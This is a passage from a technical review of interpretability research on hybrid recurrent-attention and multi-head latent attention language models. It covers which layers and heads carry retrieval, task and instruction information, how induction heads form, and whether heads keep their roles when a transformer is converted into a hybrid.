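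Classical induction has no counterpart to building the query, but question-answering transformers do. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, studied 18 transformers on tasks where the model reads a text and then a request. They copied the residual stream at the final token in the middle layers from one prompt (the donor) into another (the host). The models then typically answered the donor's request using the host's text. If the donor asked for the city in a story and the host's story was set in Paris, the answer was "Paris". The models kept more than 70% of the normal probability for the correct answer in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task.

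So transformers also process the request first and look up the answer later. The difference is in how the request reaches the final token. In a transformer, only attention can carry it there, but in Qwen3.5 and Granite, recurrent layers can do so. A search limited to attention heads could therefore find the heads that look up the answer but miss the layers that determine what they look up.

### A task that needs both kinds of layer

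Recurrent layers make a different contribution in Steifer's proof, where a model must combine the *j*-th of *n* bits with the parity of the whole string. In his hybrid, the recurrent layer tracks the parity and two attention layers look up the bit. The first attention layer finds the marker that indicates *j* and copies a code for that position to the final token. The second uses this code as its query and copies the *j*-th bit. A feed-forward layer then combines the bit with the parity.

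The network's width only has to grow with the logarithm of the length. But the input must contain every bit twice, because Gated DeltaNet's gates, as Qwen uses them, don't allow a simple switch on a single token.

A purely recurrent model learns *j* only after reading the string, so its state must distinguish any two strings that would require different answers for some *j*. There are at least $2^{n-1}$ such sets of answers. (The exponent is *n* − 1 because flipping every bit of an odd-length string also flips the parity, which leaves all the answers the same.) By the same counting argument as for copying, a state of *b* bits must therefore satisfy

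$$b \ge n - 1$$

Writing intermediate steps doesn't help, because the model can compute them only from the same state.

This limit is very high for models of realistic size. At 16 bits per number, the recurrent states of Qwen3.5-9B hold about 200 million bits, so the theorem would rule out copying by a purely recurrent model with that much state only for strings longer than about 200 million bits. Recurrent models fail to copy much shorter strings, for other reasons.

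A pure attention model can look up the *j*-th bit but has trouble with parity. At constant precision, only a limited number of tokens can have nonzero attention weight, however long the text is, so a fixed number of layers can't combine all the bits. The model therefore has to write out intermediate steps. According to Steifer, an earlier proof for the Olmo Hybrid model allowed precision to grow with length, but its result about pure attention depended on a conjecture.

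The theorem doesn't explain the Address block. In Steifer's construction, attention finds the position and builds the query, while the recurrent layer supplies a property of the whole text. His parity counter also depends on the smallest positive number the number format can represent and on how the hardware rounds it. A trained model is unlikely to have learned that exact solution, even if it uses its recurrent layers to track something similar.

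## Which layers carry the task and the instructions?

A model must identify the task it has been given as well as find information in the prompt. A prompt can set the task through examples or through an instruction such as "Answer only in French". In two small hybrids, information about the task from examples comes mainly from attention heads. In a different, mostly larger group of hybrids, following an instruction about which language to use depends mainly on the recurrent state.

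### Function-vector heads

Given "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:", a transformer can answer "Cairo". It can't have copied the answer, because "Cairo" is nowhere in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads write a compact representation of the task itself, which they call a function vector. They located the heads in three steps:

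1. They ran the model on many prompts with correct examples of one task and averaged each head's output at the final token. Averaging keeps what the prompts have in common, which is the task, and largely removes the particular question.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer showed the task.
3. In the shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

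If $a_h$ is the output of head *h* and $\bar{a}_h$ its average for the task, the head's effect is

$$\text{effect}(h) = P(\text{correct} \mid a_h := \bar{a}_h) - P(\text{correct})$$

The function-vector heads are those with the largest effect across all tasks, and the function vector for one task is the sum of their average outputs. Adding each task's vector about a third of the way up the network raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts without examples. Each vector came from only 10 of the model's 448 heads. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Both results cover only questions that each model could answer when given ten examples.

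These heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, as an induction head would, but some don't match repeated tokens in other text. The vector can also affect more than one word. With the English–French vector, GPT-J sometimes translated the word and then continued the sentence in French.

Todd and colleagues searched only attention heads, but in a hybrid the search has to include the recurrent heads.

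### Task heads in two small hybrids

Wang and colleagues did this for Zamba2-1.2B and for Hymba-1.5B, a hybrid that runs attention and Mamba in parallel and averages their outputs. They used 17 tasks that draw on stored knowledge, such as naming a country's capital, and 16 that require judging a text, such as detecting hate speech.

After ranking the heads by effect, they intervened on the top 2% to 20% in two ways. In steering, they gave the model a question without examples and added each selected head's average output to that head's output at the final token. In mean ablation, they replaced each head's output with its average over all tasks of the same type, which removes whatever distinguishes one task from another.

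On the knowledge tasks, steering the attention heads clearly improved both hybrids, while steering the Mamba heads helped only slightly. In Hymba, steering both kinds of head worked better than steering attention alone. On the text-judging tasks, steering the Mamba heads made both models worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in hybrids depends mainly on function-vector heads in the attention layers.

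The location of the top heads is stronger evidence in Zamba2 than in Hymba. Hymba has 800 attention heads and only 32 Mamba heads, so a random 2% of its heads would contain fewer than one Mamba head on average. Zamba2 has 192 attention heads and 2,368 Mamba-2 heads, so a random sample would contain mostly Mamba-2 heads.

The method may also be poor at detecting what Mamba-2 heads contribute. Wang and colleagues tested Mamba2-1.3B, which has no attention, and found that steering hardly affected it. But 16 correct examples raised its score on the knowledge tasks from 20.5 to 60.7 out of 100, close to that of Mamba-1.4B, which did respond to steering. Mamba2-1.3B can evidently learn a task from examples even though steering its heads has little effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that each head is too small to hold a task on its own. If so, the weak effect of steering Zamba2's Mamba-2 heads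 doesn't show that those heads contribute little.

The results on text-judging tasks are even harder to interpret. In Zamba2, 16 correct examples raised the score only from 34.5 to 35.0, so there was almost no learning from examples to attribute to any head.

In Hymba, removing heads from outside the top 20% did more damage than removing the selected Mamba heads. When Wang and colleagues removed heads one at a time on the knowledge tasks, the largest drop came from removing the Mamba head in the first layer. That head may not carry the task, since removing a first layer often disrupts everything after it, as with the Encode block in Qwen3.5.

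### Separating the two kinds of memory

When a hybrid has read part of a prompt, it has two records of it: the KV cache in its attention layers and the state in its recurrent layers. Afendulev and colleagues tested what each record contributes with a method they call split-prefill:

1. They divide a prompt into a context, such as a dictionary or an instruction, and a query.
2. They run the complete model on the context and save both records. The recurrent record includes the state of the short convolution.
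3. They keep both records, only the KV cache or only the recurrent state, and clear the rest.
4. They run the same query through all layers as usual and score the answer.

The third step can fail without an error message. Most public implementations use a restored recurrent state only when the model processes one token at a time. If the query arrives as a block, the recurrent layers start from an empty state, and the recurrent record appears to carry nothing. Afendulev and colleagues at first found that restoring the state in one model made no difference to the logits. When they fed in the query one token at a time, restoring the state changed the logits by up to 12.1.

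The experiments used four tasks. Two require exact retrieval, either of a value from a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries or of the item at a given position in a list of 4 to 10. The other two test how the model answers. In one, it must follow an instruction to use one of 18 languages. In the other, it must speak as a persona, such as a pirate, and another language model judges the result.

| Model | Task | Both records | KV cache only | Recurrent state only |
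|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Dictionary | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| | List position | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| | Language | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| | Persona | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | Dictionary | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| | List position | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| | Language | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| | Persona | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

Hybrid models need the KV cache for exact retrieval but rely mainly on the recurrent state to follow the language instruction. Afendulev and colleagues tested nine hybrids, including Kimi Linear, Olmo Hybrid and a version of Jamba. With the recurrent state alone, no model scored above 0.02 on retrieval. All nine followed the language instruction better with the recurrent state than with the KV cache, but the gap was much smaller in Falcon-H1-34B (0.41 with the recurrent state, 0.25 with the KV cache). On persona, the KV cache did slightly better than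 the recurrent state in Falcon-H1-7B and clearly better in Falcon-H1-34B, so attention seems to carry more of the response style in the larger Falcon models.

A model that remembered the items in a list but not their order would be right at least one time in ten by guessing, yet Qwen3.5-4B scored 0 out of 600. Either it couldn't recall the items, or it didn't try to name one. Asking it to choose from the listed items would distinguish these explanations.

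### Facts from one context, language from another

Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that clearing one record creates an unnatural input. The two records normally develop together, so some of the failures could come from the mismatch rather than from missing information. For example, an empty recurrent state normally occurs only at the beginning of a text, and a model in that state might fail to follow an instruction that is still in its KV cache.

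Their second method, state-swap, avoids empty records. They write two contexts, each with its own dictionary and language instruction, and run the model on each separately. They then combine the KV cache from the first context with the recurrent state from the second and run a shared query. Suppose the first context contains "mango=wood" and asks for French, while the second contains "mango=steel" and asks for German. If the KV cache determines the value and the recurrent state determines the language, the model should answer in German that the value is wood.

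Qwen3.5-4B did this in every case, and Falcon-H1-3B in 99%. In all nine models, the value always came from the KV cache. The language followed the recurrent state in about 71% of cases in Falcon-H1-34B and at least 87% in each of the other models.

This is stronger evidence than split-prefill because the recurrent state and the KV cache both come from complete contexts, and their instructions conflict. The combination is still artificial, and a strong signal in the recurrent state could override a weaker one in the KV cache. Pairing the KV cache with the recurrent state from a context that gives no language instruction would test whether the cache can carry the instruction by itself.

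The KV cache does contain the instruction. When Afendulev and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B which language it should use, it gave the correct name in English 90% of the time with the KV cache alone, but in the requested language only 5% of the time. With the recurrent state alone, it gave the name in the requested language ("Français") 95% of the time. Giving that answer doesn't require looking up the instruction, since a model already set to respond in French would probably output "Français" anyway. Falcon-H1-3B didn't fit the pattern, giving the name in the requested language only 10% of the time with its recurrent state alone.

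### What the recurrent state remembers about words

Afendulev and colleagues adapted a memory test from psychology to find out what the recurrent state retains about a list. The context lists words such as "bed", "rest", "pillow" and "dream", and the query asks whether the exact word "sleep" was in the list. The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

| Model | Record kept | Related word, absent | Unrelated word, absent | Word present |
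|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Recurrent state | 87% | 10% | 98% |
| | KV cache | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | Recurrent state | 45% | 0% | 72% |
| | KV cache | 5% | 1% | 71% |

With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B can identify the list's topic but not exactly which words were in it. The effect is less clear in some other models. Falcon-H1-7B often answered "yes" to unrelated words when it had only its KV cache, and Qwen3.5-27B answered "yes" to 29% of the related words with either the recurrent state or the KV cache alone.

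Interference between stored values could explain the false memories. Suppose a layer stores the same "seen" marker under the keys of nine words, and those keys overlap by 0.3 with one another and with the key for "sleep". Under the delta rule, with full write strength and no decay, a query for "sleep" returns $1 - 0.7^9 \approx 0.96$ times the marker. A query for the last word in the list returns exactly 1 times the marker, so the layer can barely distinguish the two words. Softmax attention separates them more easily because it exponentiates the scores. The explanation is therefore possible, but nobody has tested it in these models.

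In another test, the list contained "sunflower" and "moonlight", and the query asked about "sunlight". Using only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly said "yes" to 32% of such combinations, compared with 18% when the list contained only the first part, 5% with only the second and 10% with neither. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state preserves parts of words but not which parts belong together. Results from the largest Qwen model don't support this, since it accepted about half the words whether the list contained one part or both.

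A different kind of experiment also suggests that memory outside the KV cache carries information about a document. In *LatentPort* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter hybrid received a 4-billion-parameter hybrid's records of a text instead of the text itself. The larger model did 0.948 nats per token better with the correct records than with shuffled ones. The shuffling changed all the records, so this figure doesn't measure the recurrent state's share of the benefit, but other controls suggest that the benefit goes beyond the KV cache.

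### Do the two studies conflict?

Wang and colleagues found the task signal mainly in attention heads, while Afendulev and colleagues found that the recurrent state controls how the model responds. The results are compatible because the studies used different tasks, models and interventions.

Wang and colleagues set tasks through examples, while Afendulev and colleagues gave instructions or descriptions. Even in transformers, these two kinds of prompt rely on mostly different heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from both kinds. The two sets of top 20 heads had only 4 heads in common in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. The top heads for instructions also had smaller individual effects, which suggests that the instruction signal is spread across more of the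 network.

The two sets of hybrids also have no models in common. Wang and colleagues used models of about 1 billion parameters without instruction training, whereas Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B are chat models. Davidson and colleagues found that function vectors from instructions work much better in instruction-trained models.

The interventions also measure different stages. Wang and colleagues changed what heads write at the final token, just before the answer. Afendulev and colleagues changed which record carries information from the context to the query. Suppose the recurrent state carries "French" into the query and writes it at each token, and an attention head then collects it at the final token. The first method would correctly show that the attention head matters, and the second that the recurrent state does.

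Applying both methods to the same hybrid would show how much each difference matters. A researcher could put the country–capital examples in the context and clear each record in turn, then search the same model for heads that carry a language instruction.

### Why retrieval survives without the recurrent state

The split-prefill results also seem to contradict Zeng and colleagues' finding that recurrent layers build the query for retrieval. If it depends on those layers, clearing their state should prevent retrieval, but Qwen3.5-9B still answered 94% of dictionary questions using only its KV cache.

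Retrieval survives clearing the recurrent state because the model reads the question afterwards. The recurrent layers start empty but process "What is the value of mango?" normally, so the Address block can still identify "mango" as the target. Zeng and colleagues' transplants of the recurrent state changed the answer because they came later, once the state contained the target. Removing the Encode block does destroy retrieval, but removal zeroes the output of its recurrent layers at every token, including those in the question.

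The recurrent layers were also active while the model read the dictionary, and the keys and values in the cache depend on what those layers wrote to the residual stream. "KV cache only" therefore doesn't mean that attention works alone. Split-prefill shows where the dictionary is stored, but it doesn't show which layers prepared it for storage.

A further test by Afendulev and colleagues fits the same account. Retrieval failed in Qwen3.5-4B when they cleared the KV cache in the upper half of the attention layers but kept the full recurrent state. The main readers that Zeng and colleagues identified in that model, layers 19, 23 and 27, are all in the upper half.

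Moving the split to just before the final token would test the explanation directly. Clearing the recurrent state would then erase the target stored in it, and the first reader should no longer locate the correct entry. The model might still answer correctly if attention could recover the question from the KV cache.

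## Does multi-head latent attention change the heads?

A hybrid looks up facts in its KV cache, so compressing the cache, as multi-head latent attention (MLA) does, could change the heads that read it. Each head in MLA still has its own attention pattern, so induction, copying and retrieval heads could still form. There is much less evidence about which heads MLA models do develop, and the most detailed study examines a single model with 114 million parameters.

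### How heads share one vector

DeepSeek introduced MLA in DeepSeek-V2 and kept it in DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek (2024) gives the equations and dimensions. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads in each of its 61 layers and a residual stream of 7,168 numbers. At token *j*, with residual stream $x_j$, a layer first computes a latent vector $c_j$ of 512 numbers. Each head *h* then uses two matrices of its own to rebuild a key and a value of 128 numbers each:

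$$c_j = W_D\,x_j, \qquad k_{j,h} = K_h\,c_j, \qquad v_{j,h} = V_h\,c_j$$

Position enters through a separate rotary key of 64 numbers. The layer computes this key directly from the residual stream and rotates it according to the token's position, as in ordinary RoPE:

$$r_j = R_j W_R\,x_j$$

All heads share the rotary key, but each head compares it with its own rotary query, $R_i p_{i,h}$. It also has a content query, $q_{i,h}$, for the rebuilt key. The attention score adds the two comparisons:

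$$s_{ij,h} = \frac{q_{i,h}^\top k_{j,h} + (R_i\,p_{i,h})^\top r_j}{\sqrt{128+64}}$$

The softmax and the weighted sum of values work as usual. The cache needs to store only $c_j$ and $r_j$, which together take up 576 numbers per token per layer.

### Absorbing the key matrix

During generation, the model doesn't have to rebuild the keys at all. As *MLAfication* (2026) shows, the key matrix can move to the query's side of the comparison:

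$$q_{i,h}^\top K_h\,c_j = \left(K_h^\top q_{i,h}\right)^\top c_j$$

The model turns each query into a vector of 512 numbers and compares it directly with the cached latent vector. The value matrix can also merge with the output matrix. Merging doesn't work for the rotary part because the rotation between query and key depends on the distance between the tokens, so no single merged matrix is right for every distance (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Economical Inference*). MLA therefore keeps position in a separate key.

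Absorption doesn't change what a head does. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (Geens and Verhelst, 2025) treats it as multiplying the same matrices in a different order, which affects speed and energy use but not the algorithm. *TransMLA* (Meng, Yao and Zhang, 2025) notes that absorbed MLA looks like multi-query attention, in which all heads share one set of keys. But each query has already passed through its own head's key matrix, so the heads can still have completely different attention patterns.

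The attention weights are the same in both forms, so prefix-matching and retrieval scores need no adjustment. But to transplant one head's key, a researcher has to run the model in the form that rebuilds the keys. The absorbed form has no separate key for each head, and replacing $c_j$ changes the keys and values of all 128 heads at once.

### What the bottleneck restricts

The two circuits of a head now each contain the shared matrix $W_D$. The content part of the query–key circuit compares the query with $K_h W_D x_j$, and the output–value circuit writes $W_{O,h} V_h W_D x_j$. (DeepSeek-V3 also normalises the latent vector, which multiplies it by a different factor for each token.)

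MLA's bottleneck barely limits a single head, but it does restrict the layer as a whole. A head that works in 128 dimensions can read at most 128 directions of the residual stream for its keys in either architecture, and MLA provides 512. In DeepSeek-V3, however, the content keys and values of all 128 heads read from the same 512 directions, about 7% of the stream. With ordinary attention, 128 heads of this size could together read the whole stream.

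Heads also share directions in grouped-query attention. Qwen2.5-7B uses it with four key heads per layer, so its keys also read from only 512 directions, and the seven query heads in each group have to use identical keys. MLA lets every head build a different key from the layer's shared latent vector.

At B's position, an induction head's key must identify the previous token, A, and its value must identify the current token, B. In MLA, the same latent vector has to hold both pieces of information. Suppose that vector has four numbers, two for the previous token and two for the current one, with A written as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1). At B's position, the vector is (1, 0, 0, 1). The head's key matrix keeps the first two numbers and its value matrix keeps the last two, so a query for A matches the key and the head reads out B.

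A duplicate-token head in the same layer can use the last two numbers as its key, so it would ignore this position when looking for A. With absorption, the two heads' queries become (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and the layer compares both with the same cached vector.

### What to expect of previous-token and induction heads

A previous-token head can rely on the rotary part alone. Suppose the rotary key before rotation is roughly the same vector *u* at every token. If a head sets its rotary query to $R_{-1}u$, the rotary part of its score (before scaling) is

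$$(R_{-1}u)^\top R_{j-i}\,u = u^\top R_{j-i+1}\,u$$

This is largest at *j* = *i* − 1, the previous token, where no rotation is left. Another head could use $R_{-2}u$ to attend two tokens back. Sharing one rotary key therefore doesn't force the heads in a layer to attend at the same distance.

An induction head has to match content at any distance, and the content part can do this without interference from rotation. When DeepSeek extended DeepSeek-V3's context from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, it rescaled the position encoding of only the rotary key, because the content keys have no position encoding.

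The division may not be strict. The rotary key comes from the full residual stream, so its slowly rotating pairs could match content too. Earlier layers could also write position information into the stream, and that information could then enter the latent vector. A direct test would recompute each head's attention with one of the two terms removed. Removing the rotary term should eliminate the pattern of previous-token heads, and removing the content term should eliminate that of induction heads.

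It is also unclear how much the separate rotary key affects performance. DeepSeek reported that MLA did better than ordinary attention. In *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) find this surprising because MLA keeps less information. They suspect the rotary key is the reason, but knew of no ablation that had tested it.

### Five induction heads in one layer

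S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a small MLA model on web text, code and mathematics, fine-tuned it on simple stories, and then examined its heads. They describe their work as the first of its kind on MLA. Relative to the residual stream, their latent vector is much larger than DeepSeek's:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | 114M model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 24 |
| Heads per layer | 128 | 8 |
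| Residual stream | 7,168 | 512 |
| Latent vector | 512 | 128 |
| Latent vector as a share of the stream | 7% | 25% |
| Content part of each key | 128 | 48 |
| Rotary part of each key | 64 | 16 |

S and colleagues ran 50 story passages of 64 tokens each through the model and scored all 192 heads. Five qualified as induction heads, with scores between 0.19 and 0.25. All five were in layer 12, just past the middle of the network. The previous-token heads scored up to 0.97 and were mostly in layers 1 to 5, although one of the top three was in layer 10. These layers all come before layer 12, as the classical induction circuit requires.

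S and colleagues suggest that the shared latent vector causes the induction heads to gather in one layer, because induction needs keys and values that fit together, and both are computed from that vector. Five heads placed at random among 192 would all end up in the same layer less than once in a million times. But heads in the same layer train together on the same input, so their positions aren't independent. A single training run also can't show whether MLA was the cause.

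The proposed explanation also doesn't account for why several heads should share a layer. It explains only why one head's keys and values depend on each other. Every layer has its own latent vector, so an induction head in layer 14 could get matching keys and values from layer 14's vector just as easily. Lack of space is an unlikely reason too, because by the study's estimate the compression matrix $W_D$ uses only 59 of its 128 dimensions on average.

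S and colleagues contrast their result with the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues found across several layers of ordinary transformers. Those models differ from theirs in size and training data, and they acknowledge that they trained no full-attention model for comparison. Training both kinds of model on the same data, with several random starting points each, would show whether the clustering depends on MLA.

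#### Are they induction heads?

The low scores don't rule out induction. None of the five heads reaches Godey and Artzi's threshold of 0.3, but they used that threshold on repeated random tokens, where every token in the second copy had a match. In a 64-token passage of ordinary prose, many tokens have no earlier copy.

Testing on ordinary prose can also misidentify heads as induction heads. In "The dog saw a cat. The", a head that attends to animals would put some of its attention on "dog", which happens to follow the earlier "The", so it would get an induction score without matching any tokens. S and colleagues classified heads by attention alone, without measuring whether the heads copy or what happens when they are removed. The usual test on repeated random tokens would be a better start.

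In another experiment, S and colleagues added noise to early tokens and measured how much each layer's latent vector changed, giving more weight to examples where the correct answer became less likely. Layer 12 scored half as high as layer 15, which scored highest, so its role seems modest. But this experiment can't establish what the heads do either. They stress that the result is a correlation, since they didn't restore the original vectors to see whether the answer recovered.

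#### Does the latent vector discard position?

S and colleagues also trained linear probes to read five properties from the latent vector and from the full residual stream. The accuracies at layer 12 were:

| Property | Latent vector | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a character | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Identity of the token | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position, in 16 ranges | 21.7% | 37.2% |
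| Identity of the next token | 19.7% | 40.1% |

They conclude that the latent vector represents only content, and they describe the accuracy for position as near chance. But the vector does keep some information about position, though less than about content. The 21.7% accuracy is three and a half times the 6.25% expected from guessing, on a test set of about 2,560 tokens. It exceeds chance by half as much as the probe's accuracy on the residual stream does.

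It also had little position information to discard. RoPE doesn't add position to the residual stream, and the probe on the full stream was right only 37% of the time. The unrotated keys of an ordinary RoPE model might give similar results.

The result for characters is weak evidence that the latent vector preserves content. Most words in a story don't refer to a character, so a probe that always answered "no" would also score well. The result for token identity is more informative, because an induction head has to copy the token it attends to. But the matching step also requires the latent vector to contain the identity of the *previous* token, and none of the five probes tested that.

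It is also unclear how closely the model follows DeepSeek's design. The study's equations give each head its own rotary key, while DeepSeek's heads share one. The reported cache saving of 81% matches neither design. Given the model's dimensions, a shared key would save 86% and separate keys would save 75%.

### Do heads survive conversion to MLA?

Converting an existing transformer to MLA gives more direct evidence that its heads fit the new format. Meng and colleagues prove that any layer with grouped-query attention can become an MLA layer with the same cache size, if position encoding is left aside. For the keys, the conversion works as follows:

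1. Give every query head its own copy of its group's key, which changes nothing.
2. Produce the copies by repeating columns of the key matrix, not by copying the keys afterwards.
3. Factor the enlarged matrix into one matrix that compresses the residual stream and another that rebuilds the key for each head. This loses nothing, because repeated columns add no new directions.

In Qwen2.5-7B, this compresses the keys of each layer to 512 numbers and rebuilds them for 28 heads. It does the same for the values. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) writes out an intermediate form in which each head's rebuilding matrix selects the block for that head's group. According to *GQLA* (2026), TransMLA also aligns the rotary encodings of different groups while preserving the attention scores.

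An exact conversion to multi-head latent attention (MLA) leaves every head's attention pattern and output unchanged until training resumes, so all induction and retrieval heads are preserved. This proves that MLA can represent these heads, but not that a model trained with MLA from the start would learn them. The proof also uses separate compressed vectors for keys and values, whereas DeepSeek's heads must compute both from the same compressed vector.

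After converting the model to MLA, Meng and colleagues trained only the key and value matrices on instruction data. The MLA version reached a lower loss than the original model trained in the same way, and did better on mathematics and code. Heads that shared a key can now develop different ones, so some may have changed roles, but benchmark scores don't measure this.

Ji and colleagues use a conversion that does lose information. They remove the rotation from most dimensions of each key, compress what remains together with the values, and then fine-tune the model on 0.3% to 0.6% as much data as its original training used. The averages below cover six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU:

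| Cache reduction | Llama2-7B, average | Llama2-7B, MMLU | SmolLM-135M, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 41.6 | 44.3 |
| 69% | 59.5 | 41.4 | 43.1 |
| 81% | 59.6 | 40.9 | 41.8 |
| 88% | 59.0 | 40.4 | 41.0 |

Llama2-7B's MMLU scores are the most relevant here, because Bick and colleagues showed that disabling retrieval heads pushes a model towards guessing on this exam. After conversion and fine-tuning, Llama2-7B lost only about one point and stayed well above the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably kept some mechanism for selecting the answer. But fine-tuning on 6 billion tokens could have rebuilt that mechanism in other heads. Conversion keeps the heads in their original order, so a researcher could test this by scoring each head before conversion, immediately after it and after fine-tuning.

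The method also avoids the hardest part of DeepSeek's design, which is that all heads in a layer share a single rotary key. Ji and colleagues plotted four heads of Llama2-7B and found that these relied on different rotary frequencies, so the method lets each head keep the frequencies it used most. The cache sizes imply that every head in Llama2-7B kept 16 rotary dimensions of its own. The results therefore don't show whether existing heads could work with a shared key.

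### Retrieval in larger MLA models

MLA heads in full-scale models can almost certainly retrieve. DeepSeek reports that DeepSeek-V3 does well on the needle-in-a-haystack test at all lengths up to 128,000 tokens. Only the model's MLA layers move information between tokens, so MLA heads must retrieve the needle. The test doesn't show whether a small set of heads does this, as in ordinary transformers, or whether many heads do.

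*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) locates induction and retrieval heads in three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. Despite their name, these are Llama and Qwen models trained on R1's outputs. They kept their original attention layers, so their heads provide no evidence about MLA.

Kimi Linear is a more useful case because its MLA layers have no position encoding. Heads in these layers have no rotary key for finding the previous token, so the recurrent layers or their convolutions would have to record which token came before. The matching step could still happen in MLA. In the state-swap experiment by Afendulev and colleagues, Kimi Linear took the dictionary value from its KV cache. Its latent vectors therefore preserve specific facts well enough for retrieval, though the experiment doesn't identify the heads that read them.

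### Selecting tokens before attention

In DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5.2, where an indexer first selects the tokens that heads can attend to, a low retrieval score could mean either that the indexer left out the needle or that the head didn't attend to it. A researcher could tell these apart by forcing the needle into the selection and checking whether the model recovers the answer.

In *QRAE*, Tan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that respond to relevant evidence in several models, including openPangu-2.0-Flash-92B, which combines MLA with an indexer. They used 100 inputs in which a retrieved text contained the answer to a question. For each head, they added up the attention from the end of the question to the answer's tokens, and kept the heads with the highest totals. Unlike the usual retrieval score, this total measures attention before the model generates anything.

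In openPangu, the selected heads belong to the main MLA attention, not the indexer. An agent could use their attention to decide which search results to keep. This is good evidence that some MLA heads in a large model attend to relevant passages once the indexer has selected those passages.

As with sliding windows, tests on short prompts can give misleading results. GLM-5.2's indexer can select every token in a prompt of up to 2,048 tokens, so the standard induction test, which uses short prompts, would miss any effect of the selection. On longer prompts, all the heads in a layer have to share the same selected tokens. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one, while an induction head may have to attend to a token many thousands of positions earlier.

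## Do heads keep their roles when a transformer is converted into a hybrid?

Retrieval heads mostly stay important if the conversion leaves them as attention heads, although their order of importance can change a lot. Recurrent heads trained to replace them also learn to retrieve, but less well. Much less is known about induction heads and function-vector heads, because conversion studies have focused on retrieval.

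### Why conversion is the cleanest comparison

Two separately trained models differ in data, size and random starting weights as well as architecture. If a head found in one model is missing from the same position in the other, it may have formed elsewhere. The positions of retrieval heads already differ between unrelated families of transformers.

Conversion removes most of these differences. A researcher takes a trained transformer (the teacher), replaces some of its attention with recurrent layers, and trains the resulting model (the student) to imitate the teacher. The student keeps the teacher's depth and starts with its feed-forward layers, so layer 17 of the student corresponds to layer 17 of the teacher. The researcher can rank the heads before conversion, test the same heads afterwards, and restore an original head. Conversion to MLA allows similar comparisons but leaves full attention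 in place.

### Training a student layer by layer

Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, describe the three stages of MOHAWK, the method that produced Llamba-8B from Llama-3.1-8B:

1. **Match the mixing matrices.** The teacher's attention layer and the student's recurrent layer receive the same input. Training brings the student's matrix $M_S$, which is implicit in its update rule, close to the teacher's attention matrix $M_T$.
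2. **Match the outputs.** Training brings the output of each student block, $B_S$, close to that of the teacher's block, $B_T$.
3. **Match the predictions.** The student takes over the teacher's remaining weights, and training adjusts the whole model to reproduce the teacher's next-token probabilities.

For an input *u*, the first two stages minimise

$$\lVert M_T(u) - M_S(u)\rVert_F \qquad\text{and then}\qquad \lVert B_T(u) - B_S(u)\rVert_2^2$$

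Here *u* always comes from the teacher's previous layer, so all layers can train in parallel.

The first stage trained each recurrent layer to reproduce the attention matrices of the teacher's layer at the same depth, which helps explain why Llamba-8B has its critical heads in the same layers as Llama, 16 and 17.

### Llamba's weaker heads

In Llama, heads 24 and 27 of layer 17 are both strong Aggregate heads. In Llamba, the strongest head in that layer, head 31, is only moderately important, and removing any of the others has little effect. The layer kept its role, but no single head performs that role as one did in the teacher model.

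Bick and colleagues put Llama's layers back one at a time in a different student model, assembled from separately trained layers without end-to-end training. This student scored 64% on tests of general knowledge, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, against Llama's 67%. Restoring head 24 of layer 17 raised the MMLU score to 44%, and adding head 27 raised it to 50%, the same as restoring the whole layer.

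The two heads don't account for the remaining 17 points. Layers that have never trained together also pass on errors that later layers can't correct. The finished Llamba-8B, which was trained end to end, scores about 61% on MMLU without any attention. The 33% score therefore exaggerates how badly recurrent layers select answers, though it does show which layer was hardest to replace.

### Keeping only the retrieval heads

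Bick and colleagues (2026) ranked the 512 attention heads of the teacher, Llama-3.2-1B, by removing each in turn and measuring accuracy on the dictionary task. They kept the top-ranked heads and replaced the others with Mamba-2 heads, so a single layer could contain both kinds. They skipped the matrix-matching stage because the retained heads already fit the teacher's residual stream. The student trained on 12 billion tokens.

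#### Do the retained heads stay critical?

In a student with 20 attention heads and 492 recurrent heads, Bick and colleagues again removed one head at a time. Removing any one of 11 attention heads lowered accuracy on the dictionary task to below 70%, but only 5 recurrent heads had the same effect. Most retrieval therefore still depended on the retained attention heads.

However, the ranking changed considerably. The teacher's most important head was in layer 9. The student keeps only this attention head in that layer, and removing it left accuracy at 33%, making it the student's sixth most important attention head. The teacher's second most important head was in layer 4. The student keeps two attention heads there, and removing either left accuracy at about 80%, so neither counts as critical any more.

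One recurrent head in layer 9 is also essential, since accuracy fell to 1.6% without it. It may have taken over a function of the attention head in the same layer, or it may prepare information that attention later retrieves, as the Address block does in Qwen3.5. Ablation can't distinguish between these explanations. Transplanting the head's output between prompts with different questions would show whether that output encodes the target of the search.

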